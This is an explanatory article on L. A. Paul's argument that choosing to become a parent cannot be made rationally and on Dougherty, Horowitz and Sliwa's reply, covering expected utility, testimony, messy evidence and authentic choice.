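# "Expecting the Unexpected": Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa against L. A. Paul on transformative experience

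## Paul's argument that some experiences cannot be rationally chosen

A transformative experience, in the philosopher L. A. Paul's sense, teaches a person something that only the experience could teach, and also changes what that person cares about. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child on the basis of what parenthood would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like, so new experiences pose no special problem for the standard theory of rational choice.

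Paul's article circulated online in its final typeset form from 2013 at the latest, but reached print only in the April 2015 issue of the journal *Res Philosophica*, which also carried the reply. In the meantime, Paul published a more developed version of the argument in a book, *Transformative Experience* (2014). Dougherty and colleagues respond mainly to the article and discuss the book towards the end of their paper.

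### Expected utility

The standard theory, decision theory, concerns choice under uncertainty, and it needs two kinds of number. A utility measures how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. A credence measures how likely the agent takes something to be, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). If an option A has n possible outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and the agent's credences that A will result in each of them are c₁ to cₙ, then the expected utility of A is

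EU(A) = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

and the rule is to choose an option whose expected utility is highest.

Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry, since the umbrella is a nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Carrying it then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the commuter should carry it. With a credence of 0.2, the figures are 7.6 and 8, so the commuter should leave it at home. The commuter can decide this way without knowing whether it will rain, but needs a utility for each outcome. Paul's argument is about cases where one of those utilities is missing.

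Paul allows that ordinary people can choose rationally with rough estimates and some mistaken beliefs, as long as their estimates have some basis. A traveller who takes the train because she is convinced, without any grounds, that the plane will crash may maximise expected utility and still choose irrationally.

Paul also takes utilities and credences to be real states of mind that a person can consult while deliberating. Many economists instead treat utility as a summary of a person's pattern of choices. Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), points out that on this view, deciding to become a parent is rational as long as the person's preferences satisfy certain formal axioms. A missing utility value could not then prevent a rational choice. But Dougherty and colleagues also want decision theory to guide deliberation, so their disagreement with Paul is not about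 how to interpret utility.

### Mary and the colour red

To show how a utility could be missing, Paul borrows a character from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything science can teach about light and vision. Yet when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Philosophers call what an experience is like its phenomenal character. Jackson used Mary to argue against physicalism, roughly the view that all facts are physical facts. Paul takes no side on physicalism. The argument about choice requires only that some knowledge is, in practice, available through experience alone.

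Paul then changes the case slightly so that Mary knows less. Jackson's Mary has a completed neuroscience and might be able to work out which emotions seeing red would cause in her. Paul's Mary has no such science, because real people don't have it when they make decisions. She does not know what red looks like, and therefore does not know whether seeing it will bring elation or dread. Even if she somehow learned which emotion she would feel, such as joy, she would not know what it is like to feel it while seeing red. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know the value of what seeing red will be like for her. Paul does not separate not knowing which feeling will come from not knowing what a particular feeling is like, a distinction Dougherty and colleagues later draw.

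### Epistemic and personal transformation

An experience is epistemically transformative for a person who cannot know its phenomenal character before having it. Seeing red is one such experience for Mary. A more ordinary case is a first taste of durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a traveller at breakfast in Thailand who must choose between pineapple, which the traveller likes, and durian, which the traveller has never eaten. The traveller cannot choose by asking which taste is preferable. In the formula, pineapple might have a utility of 6. The credence that ordering durian leads to tasting durian is close to 1, but the traveller cannot assign a utility to tasting durian to multiply by that credence.

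The traveller's choice of breakfast matters little. The traveller can toss a coin, and will want much the same things from life afterwards. A personally transformative experience, by contrast, changes a person's core preferences or sense of who they are. Paul's main example is having a first child, which is usually transformative in both ways. Before it happens, nobody has seen and held a newborn of their own. Paul argues that looking after other people's children is no substitute, partly because pregnancy and birth bring large hormonal changes in mothers, and new fathers undergo some too. A new parent may also come to care less about a career, or feel differently about a partner or the cat. Some parents do not change in this way, but Paul thinks a person cannot find out beforehand whether she will be one of them.

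Paul opens the book with a more fanciful example. In the first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, the reader has a single chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all done it, and they say that life is far better now but that no human could understand why. A human cannot know what the new life would be like. The bite would also change what the person wants, which raises a separate question about whose preferences should count. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) reserves the plain term "transformative experience" for cases like this one and parenthood, which change both what a person knows and what the person wants. Eating a durian does not qualify under that definition.

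### Subjective value

The utility of having a child can depend on many things, including its effect on the environment or a wish to pass on one's genes. Paul focuses on subjective value, which depends on what living through an outcome is like for the person. This covers more than pleasure and pain. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, quotes Paul's explanation that subjective value can also arise from rich experiences that involve a person's beliefs, emotions and desires.

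Paul says that people ordinarily find out the subjective value of a future outcome by imagining themselves in it. Guides for prospective parents encourage this, asking readers to picture themselves in five or ten years and consider whether they would be happy as a mother or father. In a passage from the book that Villiger quotes, Paul describes the method more formally as mentally simulating each outcome and then assigning it a subjective value. But if an experience is sufficiently new, the person has nothing on which to base the simulation.

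Paul's evidence that people decide this way is cultural rather than experimental, and consists of parenting guides, the general approval of family planning, and programmes that give teenagers a doll that cries three times a night. Paul also grants that the practice is recent. Before contraception was widely available, many people had children without choosing to, and those who did choose often wanted an heir or more help on the farm. The claim is therefore about a norm in present-day affluent societies, and the argument does not apply to someone who rejects that norm. Paul thinks people would lose a lot by rejecting it, for reasons to do with what makes a choice authentically one's own.

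Paul argues that a person can't keep the norm and decide on other grounds by leaving out the unknown value of the experience, because that value may be too large to ignore. Someone who wants a child to pass on some DNA still has to weigh that against what raising the child would be like, and the experience could be so good or so bad that it swamps the genetic motive.

### The argument in five steps

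Dougherty and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as four premises and a conclusion. In slightly different words:

1. In some life decisions, including the decision whether to have a child, one of the options has some chance of leading to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. If an experience would be epistemically transformative for someone, she does not know in advance what it would be like.
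3. If she does not know what an experience is like, she cannot rationally judge the subjective value, for her, of an outcome that consists in having it.
4. If she cannot rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.
5. Therefore there are life decisions, including the decision whether to have a child, that a person cannot make rationally.

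The argument becomes an objection to decision theory in particular if we read "judge the subjective value" as "assign a utility". Dougherty and colleagues consider the argument plainly valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the four premises must accept the conclusion. Strictly, for the argument to be valid, premise 4 must cover options that only might lead to the experience, because premise 1 establishes only a chance of it. This extension is natural because the expected utility formula requires a utility for every outcome with a credence above zero.

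Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept premise 2, about not knowing in advance, as true by definition. They add in a footnote that it holds only for complete knowledge of what an experience is like, since a person may have partial knowledge beforehand. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and that some versions of Paul's argument may therefore use "know" in two different senses. The footnote matters because, if premise 2 rules out only complete knowledge, Paul needs premise 3 to rule out any use of partial knowledge in judging value, which is a much stronger claim.

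Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa call premise 4, which links judging value to choosing, highly plausible. Paul supports it by looking at decision rules designed for people who have no credences. The cautious "maximin" rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the hopeful "maximax" rule selects the option whose best outcome is best. Both rules have to rank outcomes, so, like the expected utility formula, they can't be applied when an outcome's utility is unknown. As worded, the premise is a little too strong even for Paul, who allows that a foreigner offered a large reward for tasting Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, could rationally accept no matter how it tastes. The premise is defensible only where the unknown subjective value might be large enough to change the decision. Paul thinks having a child is such a case.

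"Expecting the Unexpected" examines the remaining premises, 1 and 3, at length. Paul's case for premise 1 is the account of parenthood given above. Dougherty and colleagues do not deny that such decisions exist, but they object that almost every decision turns out to be one.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reject premise 3, on which the whole dispute depends. Paul compares the prospective parent to someone who holds a lottery ticket without knowing the prize, and so cannot say what winning would be worth. Even if a guess turned out to be right, it would not have been reasonable to rely on it. Paul also thinks it does not help to divide the unknown outcome into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" and give each a utility, because one would still have to taste Vegemite to know how intense the delight or disgust would be. Dougherty and colleagues reply that other evidence,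 such as reports from people who have had the experience, can support an estimate.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's reconstruction also has a stronger conclusion than Paul's argument. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), a set of replies in the same journal issue, Paul claims that someone who does not know what being a parent is like cannot rationally decide whether to become one if she bases the decision on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. The last line of the reconstruction omits that condition. Paul does not argue that parents were irrational to have children, and she allows for deciding on moral or other grounds.

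### From the article to the book

The five steps don't mention high stakes or changed preferences. In the article, Paul applies the same reasoning to Mary's first sight of red and to a first taste of Vegemite, and Dougherty and colleagues observe that it would equally rule out a rational decision to try Szechuan peppercorns or have a first kiss. In the book, and in comments on a draft of the reply at a 2014 conference, Paul narrowed the claim to choices that would change a person's life in a significant new way. Paul says in the later summary that people can try trivial novelties or skip them and move on.

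In the remaining choices, the person does not know what the experience is like and faces other problems too. People who have had the experience disagree about it, or their reports are inconclusive. The experience may also change the core preferences by which the person would judge it. In a passage that Bykvist quotes, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because the person does not know the value of the outcome now and might value it quite differently afterwards. Paul does not tell readers of the book to ignore testimony, which *Becoming a Vampire* describes as useful but incomplete. At the end of the book, she proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become.

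Premise 3 is a universal claim, so one clear case of a person rationally valuing an unfamiliar experience is enough to refute the article's argument. Such a case does little to refute the book's narrower argument, because Dougherty and colleagues agree that decision theory may struggle with these weightier choices. They therefore have to argue that the conflicting evidence and changing preferences explain the difficulty, and that the novelty of the experience adds nothing to it.

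## Estimating the value of an experience one has never had

### How far the argument reaches

Dougherty and colleagues begin with premise 1, that some life decisions carry a chance of an epistemically transformative experience. Suppose Mary has escaped from her black-and-white room and is asked on a date for the first time. If she has even a small credence that accepting will one day lead to her becoming a parent, the expected utility formula needs a utility for that outcome, and Paul's argument implies that she cannot assign one. Mary has also never flown in an aeroplane, grieved for anyone or ridden a roller coaster, and leaving the room might lead to any of these. Most people face the same problem to a lesser degree, since almost any choice has some chance of leading to an experience they have never had. So if Paul's argument works, decision theory can guide almost no decisions.

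Paul could accept this sweeping conclusion, but Dougherty and colleagues treat it as a reason to look harder at premise 3. Paul could also try to show that the conclusion does not extend to choices like Mary's. Let u be the unknown utility of becoming a parent, and let Mary's credence that she will become one be p if she goes on the date and q if she stays at home. The unknown outcome then contributes (p − q)u to the difference between the two expected utilities. If p and q are equal, this term is zero, and if they are nearly equal, it matters only if u is enormous. So Mary can decide about the date as long as she can rule out an enormous u. But to rule that out, she has to make a rough judgement about the value of an experience she has never had, which premise 3 says she cannot rationally do. Paul must either accept that decision theory cannot guide choices about first dates or allow such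 rough judgements and explain why nobody can make them about having a child.

Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, makes a related objection to Paul's claim that looking after other people's children is no substitute for having one's own. Krishnamurthy replies that every experience differs somewhat from earlier ones. Someone who has often eaten chocolate ice cream has not eaten it on this day, in this weather and in this mood. If any difference were enough to make past experience useless, most everyday choices would be irrational, so Paul's argument "proves too much". Paul can answer that another bowl of ice cream is the same kind of experience and a first child is not, but she then has to say how much resemblance is enough for past experience to be useful.

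Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, sees some truth in Paul's position for a narrow class of choices, such as trying a new taste in safe surroundings. In her book, Paul narrows the claim in nearly the opposite direction, towards life-changing choices.

### What an experience is like and how good it is

According to Premise 3, a person must know what an experience is like to judge its value. Dougherty and colleagues reply that an experience's value for a particular person is distinct from its phenomenal character, or what it is like. Mary might prefer sweet things to salty ones while her guard has the opposite tastes, so tasting sugar would be more valuable to her than to him. Someone might therefore have evidence about an experience's value without knowing what it is like.

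The sugar example does not establish this last step, because two things can be distinct and still be impossible to learn about separately, so the argument depends on further cases. A woman who has never given birth can judge that prolonged labour is bad without knowing what it is like, and people who have never spent a year in solitary confinement in a high-security prison can judge that it would be bad too. These judgements concern the experience itself, so it makes no difference that labour may end with the birth of a much-loved child. The same applies to good experiences. Mary has never loved someone who loved her back, but the novels in her room give her grounds for thinking that she would value it. People can estimate an experience's value without knowing its character, even though Paul is right that the value usually depends on the character. Similarly, people can learn the score of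 a football match without having watched it, even though the score depends on what happened in the match.

These cases refute premise 3 as a universal claim. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that Paul herself seems to allow exceptions, since she thinks a person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark. Someone who has never been mauled lacks what Friedman calls "exact phenomenal information", the knowledge of an experience that only having it can provide. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that this person would find being mauled ecstatic, and Friedman asks why the possibility of being an unusual parent should count for so much more.

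One answer is that reports of shark attacks nearly all agree, whereas reports of parenthood conflict. Another, from *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024), is that a transformative experience creates a problem only if it could satisfy some of a person's new core preferences and frustrate others. Both answers help Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, because being mauled by a shark and having a first child are equally new to someone who has experienced neither, so newness can't explain the difference between them.

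### Testimony

Dougherty and colleagues describe three sources of evidence about the value of an unfamiliar experience. The first is evaluative testimony, meaning other people's reports of how good or bad an experience was, rather than what it was like. In their example, Mary reads a flyer for a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", in which customers have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of people who have been inside greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. Real examples tend to involve extreme pleasure or pain. The three authors say they have never been tortured, but could rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

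Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, makes almost the same argument with two boxes. Everyone who has opened the first reports an amazing new experience and seems to have led a more fulfilling life since. Everyone who has opened the second reports a horrible new experience and seems to have been less happy ever since. Harman adds that opening the first box is rational even if it turns out badly, because whether a choice is rational depends on the evidence available at the time.

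Harman then imagines Cecile, who cannot picture the devotion or the sleeplessness that parents describe. She can ask parents, and older people without children, what has been good and bad in their lives. Some of their answers may be incomplete. For a long time, Harman says, people did not openly discuss rates of postpartum depression. Bad information may lead Cecile to a worse decision, but she can still decide rationally on the evidence she has.

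Some experimental evidence supports relying on other people's reports. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert 2009) reports two experiments with undergraduates, one on a five-minute speed date (25 participants) and one on receiving an evaluation from a peer (88 participants). According to the university's own account, the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), some women saw a man's profile and photograph before predicting how much they would enjoy the date, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. Yet both groups expected the profile and photograph to be more useful, and said they would prefer to have them next time. The experiments show that a stranger's rating can be a better guide than a description of the event, but a short date is not a radically new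 experience, and the students heard from people much like themselves.

### Behaviour and likeness

People also learn about the value of experiences by watching others have them. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a dog, Sparky, bounding along a beach, diving into the sea for a tennis ball and chasing a seagull, his tail wagging all the while. Anyone can see that Sparky is enjoying himself, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog at the beach. Similarly, footage of a drunk woman laughing and telling her friends how much she loves them suggests to Mary, who has never drunk alcohol, that the woman is having a good time. If Mary sees someone with severe depression stop eating and avoid company, she can tell that the experience is bad.

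Behaviour and testimony are evidence about other people, so Mary can use them to draw a conclusion about herself only if she assumes that she is enough like those people. The third source is therefore important, because it combines her own past reactions with partial knowledge of the new experience. Mary has never tasted Vegemite, but she can read that it is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If foods like these have always revolted her, Vegemite probably will too. Unlike evaluative testimony, a description of Vegemite as salty leaves Mary to judge from her own tastes whether she would like it.

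Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that a childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children, enjoys watching them develop and does not much mind the unpleasant tasks has some basis for estimating how much he would value being a parent, even though he does not fully know what it is like. Krishnamurthy makes a similar point with a variation on Mary's room. If the room were pink, Mary could learn something about seeing red from seeing pink. Likewise, most prospective parents have spent enough time around children to learn something about what being a parent is like. Harman goes further and denies that parenthood was epistemically transformative for her. She had a sister seven years younger and had loved a close friend's baby, and she says that loving her own child felt much as she had imagined.

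Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, offers a more general account. What an experience is like for someone depends on the experience's other features and on what the person is like. "Supertasters", who have unusually numerous and sensitive taste buds, tend to dislike strong flavours. A supertaster who knows that Vegemite is very salty can therefore predict that she won't enjoy it, without knowing how it will taste. Sharadin calls such generalisations "linking principles", and finds one for parenthood in research on depression. Depression in parents is linked to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of children with such disorders report more stress and lower well-being. A depressed person thus has some reason, though not a decisive one, to expect that having a child now would be a bad experience.

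Sharadin claims only that people can predict whether an experience will be good or bad, and thinks this is enough because Paul says that the distinctive experience of having a child may outweigh everything else. This seems insufficient, because a life without children may also be good, and to compare the two a person needs some idea of how good each would be. The approach of Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa is more useful because it allows for credences about how much a person would value an experience.

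### The durian with numbers

In a simplified version of the durian case, Mary reads that half of those who eat durian quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that she should have a credence of 0.5 that she would like it. They do not assign utilities, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that eating durian has a utility of +4 if Mary likes it and −2 if she doesn't, and that not eating it has a utility of 0. Then

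EU(eat) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1

and she should eat it. The authors add that a risk-averse Mary should decline. On the standard theory, her caution has to show up in the utilities. If she minded nausea enough to give it −6, the expected utility would be −1.

Paul objected to dividing outcomes in this way on the grounds that only tasting reveals how intense the reaction will be. But people who have tasted durian can also report how intense their reactions were. Mary has quite liked some foods and felt slightly sick after eating others, so she understands these reports well enough to compare durian with those foods. If she is unsure how strong her reaction would be, she can divide the outcomes further into mild and severe nausea and assign each a credence and a utility. She can then replace the utility she could not specify with an average of the utilities it might have, weighted by her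 credences, which is all the formula requires.

### Which experience, and what it is like

Dougherty and colleagues think that Paul's argument seems convincing partly because it mixes two kinds of ignorance. Which-ignorance is not knowing which of several experiences one will have, and qualia-ignorance is not knowing what a particular experience is like. A person under a grey sky may not know whether she will walk home wet or dry, but she is familiar with both, so she has which-ignorance without qualia-ignorance. Humans have the reverse if there is a single experience that a bat has when it finds an insect by echolocation, because they know which experience is in question but not what it is like.

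Paul's Mary does not know whether seeing red will bring joy or fear. Dougherty and colleagues believe this which-ignorance explains most of our sense that she cannot estimate the experience's value. If someone she trusted told her she would feel joy, she would have good reason to expect something pleasant. Harman draws the same distinction for pregnancy. A woman cannot know whether she will have postpartum depression, but if she has been depressed before, she may know a lot about what it would be like.

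Decision theory is designed for people who don't know which outcome will occur, such as a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, so this ignorance alone is no objection to it. The problem arises when a person cannot tell what credences to have in the possible outcomes.

### When the evidence is sparse or messy

Dougherty and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger in the street takes three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and then a travel-size tube of toothpaste. You now have some evidence about whether toothpaste will come out next, but it is hard to say how confident that evidence should make you.

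In the more realistic version of the durian case, Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and her guards say it is no big deal either way. Mary does not know how many people the guidebook's writers asked, or whether the majority was 90 per cent or 50.01 per cent. She also does not know how much pleasure to expect from a "delicacy".

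With the illustrative utilities above, and a credence of p that Mary will like durian, the expected utility of eating it is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. This is positive whenever p is above one third, so Mary does not need an exact figure. If she could be sure that even a slim majority liked durian and that she was typical of the population, she should eat it, but she can't be sure of either. Suppose her evidence supports only a range of credences from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected utility then ranges from −0.2 to +2.8, and the rule of maximizing expected utility no longer settles the choice. A cautious person might go by the lowest figure and abstain, while a more permissive rule would allow either option.

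Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should ever be in this state. One extreme response to messy evidence is to form no opinion, but that ignores the information one does have. Others accept imprecise credences (Dougherty and colleagues call them "mushy"), which use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Supporters think a single number would be more precise than the evidence warrants.

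Elga disagrees, and gives the example of two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it seems irrational to turn both down. Yet someone whose credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 could refuse both under many rules for imprecise credences, because each bet looks bad at one end of that range.

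Dougherty and colleagues do not take a side. Their argument depends only on the dispute being about evidence in general, including evidence about ordinary things such as toothpaste.

### Whether novelty makes the evidence worse

Dougherty and colleagues conclude from this that the novelty of an experience does "no special work". Their cases show that novelty and messy evidence can each occur without the other. Elga's bag involves messy evidence about familiar objects, while the Mystery Closet involves a new experience about which there is excellent evidence.

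Novelty might still tend to make evidence worse. Someone who has eaten durian twenty times does not need to know how the guidebook's writers counted their majority, because she remembers whether she liked it. Mary has no such memory and must rely on the guidebook, the pen pal and the guards. Novelty may make no further difference to what a person should choose once her evidence is fixed, but it affects what evidence she has. The claim that novelty does "no special work" is therefore too strong if it means that novelty never contributes to the difficulty. It is more defensible if it means that novelty creates no new kind of difficulty, since a missing memory is one gap in the evidence among others.

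Lacking a memory of an experience matters less if such memories are imperfect too, as Cath argues they are. The parent of an eight-year-old who tries to imagine having a newborn again will recapture only part of the experience. Cath calls knowledge from having had an experience "gold", knowledge from similar experiences and testimony "silver", and knowledge from testimony and books alone "bronze". An ambulance officer who reads a book about going to war can have silver knowledge of it. If a faded memory is good enough for a rough estimate of value, silver knowledge might be too.

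Cath makes an exception for entirely new senses. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has one chance at surgery that would let him see. He has no memory of seeing, and nothing he has heard or touched is similar enough to help him imagine it, so he would have to rely much more on what other people say and do.

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, looked for an effect of transformative experience in existing studies of how well people predict their own happiness. They took the studies from an earlier meta-analysis and classed an event as transformative if it was both new to the participants and likely to change their preferences. The average error was almost the same for transformative events (0.706) as for others (0.697), on a scale where 0.5 to 0.8 counts as a medium-sized effect. But only four studies, with 926 participants,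 concerned transformative events, compared with 44 studies and 4,104 participants for the rest. That is too few studies to represent the full range of transformative events, from illness to parenthood.

Mathony and Messerli also admit that they cannot tell whether participants imagined the event or relied on what they knew about other people. This weakens the result as a test of Paul's claims about imagination. This uncertainty matters less to Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who say only that people can estimate the value somehow.

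A small virtual-reality experiment suggests the opposite. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* found that the more common an event was in everyday life, the more accurately people predicted how emotionally aroused they would feel. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers analysed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral events separately, so the evidence is weak. How often an event happens is only a rough guide to whether someone has ever experienced it.

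Parents are best placed to report on parenthood, but their view of it may be biased. Harman observes that it is reasonable for parents who love their children to be glad they had them, even if their lives would otherwise have gone better. A woman who had a son as a teenager may be glad that he exists and still think that she should have waited. A parent who confuses being glad to have a child with being better off for it may tell Cecile that having children improved their life when it did not. Harman's remedy is to ask for reasons, and to give less weight to a judgement that rests only on attachment to the child. The bias comes from the attachment and not from the novelty of the experience, which supports Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. In practice, though, the two problems occur together, since a childless person needs testimony most and has to get much of it from parents.

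New experiences may also have outcomes that a person has not thought of. Mary can divide her credence between liking and disliking durian because she can list those possibilities. Villiger notes that some philosophers treat Paul's problem as a case of "awareness growth", in which a person becomes aware of more possible outcomes. Decision theorists and economists were studying awareness growth long before Paul's book. But it is harder to fit into the expected utility formula than messy evidence, because an outcome that nobody has thought of has neither a credence nor a utility. Testimony can help a little, since people who have had the experience may know of outcomes that a newcomer would not think of.

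## Paul's response: testimony and authentic choice

Paul accepts more of her critics' case than her original article would suggest. In a footnote, Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul privately agreed that Mary can rationally believe what other people say about the Mystery Closet, and about durian, which is liked by half of those who try it. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul writes that in one sense expert advice solves the problem of the missing value, because it supplies information about values that people can't get for themselves. Her remaining objections are about how much people's reports vary, whether a person has any utility for an outcome she cannot imagine, and above all whether a choice made on other people's word is authentic.

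### When people's reports disagree

Paul told Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa that people often differ widely in how much they value the same new experience. They agree that this makes testimony harder to use, but doubt that the novelty of the experience causes the difficulty. Paul herself can't treat disagreement alone as the obstacle, since she accepts the durian case, where reports are evenly split. Mary can cope with the split because she knows the proportions and has no reason to think she is more like one half than the other. Prospective parents usually don't know the proportions, and usually have some reason to think they are more like one group than another.

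Sarah Moss has turned this into an argument on Paul's behalf. She holds that a credence, like a belief, can count as knowledge, but only if the person can rule out the relevant alternatives. Chan (2023), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Transformative Experience", illustrates the point with childbirth. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience, because she may belong to a group with different statistics, which Moss calls an "alternative reference class".

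If she knows the figures for each group, she can allow for this. Suppose a fifth of the women decline an epidural, and 10 per cent of those women find the experience miraculous. If the overall rate is 50 per cent, the rate among the others must be 60 per cent. If her credence that she will decline is 0.5, her credence that the experience will be miraculous should be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. But a prospective parent rarely knows which of her traits matter, or what parents who share them report.

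Moss adds that a credence can give someone a reason to act only if it counts as knowledge. Someone who knows only that a probability lies within some range must therefore choose as a person with that imprecise credence would. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, objects that this argument leaves out what is distinctive about Paul's. He imagines a doctor treating a serious illness with a drug that cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial and made 2 per cent much worse. The doctor can't rule out that this patient belongs to a group with a different success rate, so by Moss's standard a credence of 0.98 in a cure gives the doctor no reason to prescribe the drug. Moss's argument thus applies even though the doctor is choosing for someone else and the decision need not involve a new kind of experience.

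Moss has a good explanation of why statistics about parents can seem unhelpful, but it supports Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Not knowing which statistics apply to oneself is another way for evidence to be messy, and the problem arises in medicine as much as in parenthood.

### Whether an unimaginable outcome has a utility

All these calculations assume that there is a utility to estimate, which Paul denies in a passage from *Transformative Choice* that Villiger quotes. She argues that someone facing an epistemically transformative experience cannot represent the outcome in the necessary way, and so lacks the desires and beliefs that a real preference requires. This claim is stronger than the article's comparison with a lottery ticket. Someone who holds a ticket without knowing the prize is ignorant of a value that exists, whereas on her view there would be no value to know.

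In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew takes Paul's argument to be only about ignorance, and proposes treating an unknown utility like any other unknown fact, such as the weather. A prospective parent can list "being a parent has a utility of 10 for me" and "being a parent has a utility of 3 for me" as possible states of the world and give each a credence. She doesn't have to imagine parenthood to do this, because utilities are just numbers, and she can gather evidence about which number is hers.

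In the later paper, Pettigrew works through a simplified example about adoption. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value parenthood above everything else in their lives and give it a utility of 10. Another 60 per cent find it good, but no better than a close friendship or a successful career, and give it 3. The remaining 30 per cent would rather not have had the experience and give it −12. If a person adopts these proportions as her credences, and is certain that her application would succeed, then

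EU(apply) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If staying childless has a utility of 0, she should not apply, even though 70 per cent of parents value the experience. But suppose she learns that among people like her only 20 per cent are in the unhappy group and 70 per cent are in the middle one. The expected utility is then +0.7, and she should apply. The answer to Moss's question about which group's reports to use can therefore change whether she should apply.

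This deals with a utility the person has but doesn't know, but it is not clear that it deals with one she doesn't yet have. If she has no utility for parenthood now, Pettigrew's states can only describe the utility she would give it after becoming a parent. She can try to predict that utility, but it is a further question whether it should guide her choice now. That question hardly arises for the Mystery Closet, since nobody suggests that the closet changes what its visitors care about. But Mary can't imagine the experience in the closet either, and Paul accepts that she can rationally believe the reports about it. If those reports also give Mary a reason to go in, a description such as "something that people like me greatly value" must be enough for her to form a preference. Paul would have to explain why a similar description of parenthood is not enough.

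Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, raises a different problem for Pettigrew, who uses a standard method of measuring an outcome's utility by comparing it with gambles. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 10 and the worst has 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. The method assumes that chances have no value of their own. Randell replies that danger is part of what makes mountaineering valuable, and that something similar is true of many transformative experiences. A new teacher, for example, risks becoming as jaded as some colleagues, and can take pride in not having done so. If Randell is right, the method will sometimes give the wrong utilities. But experienced mountaineers value danger too, so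 this problem does not depend on novelty either.

### Sally and Anne

Paul's most important objection is that a choice can be rational without being authentic. In the original article, she imagines Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy, but decides against it simply because she knows that staying childless will maximise her utility. She also imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but has one because she knows that doing so will maximise her utility. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, because each woman ignores her own preferences about what her life would be like and relies on external reasons.

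Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne's decision bizarre. Anne's utility depends on how well her preferences are satisfied, including her preferences about what her life is like. So if she has learned that having a child would maximise her utility, she has learned something about her own preferences. She used to expect that having a child would make her miserable, and changed her mind after hearing how happy other parents are.

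The example is odd partly because of the word "knows". Anne can't know from a survey of parents how she in particular would fare, and it would be strange for her to drop a lifelong conviction because of an average. But this worry is about the strength of her evidence, not the authenticity of her choice.

Paul's description of Sally also raises a difficulty. As Villiger explains Paul's view, an authentic choice requires mental simulation, which a new experience rules out. Sally has never had a child, so her conviction that she would be happy as a mother fails this test too. Villiger reports the philosopher Khan's related objection that Paul makes imaginative acquaintance a condition of both rational and authentic preferences. On those definitions, Sally cannot be giving up an authentic preference for a rational one, because she never had an authentic preference about motherhood.

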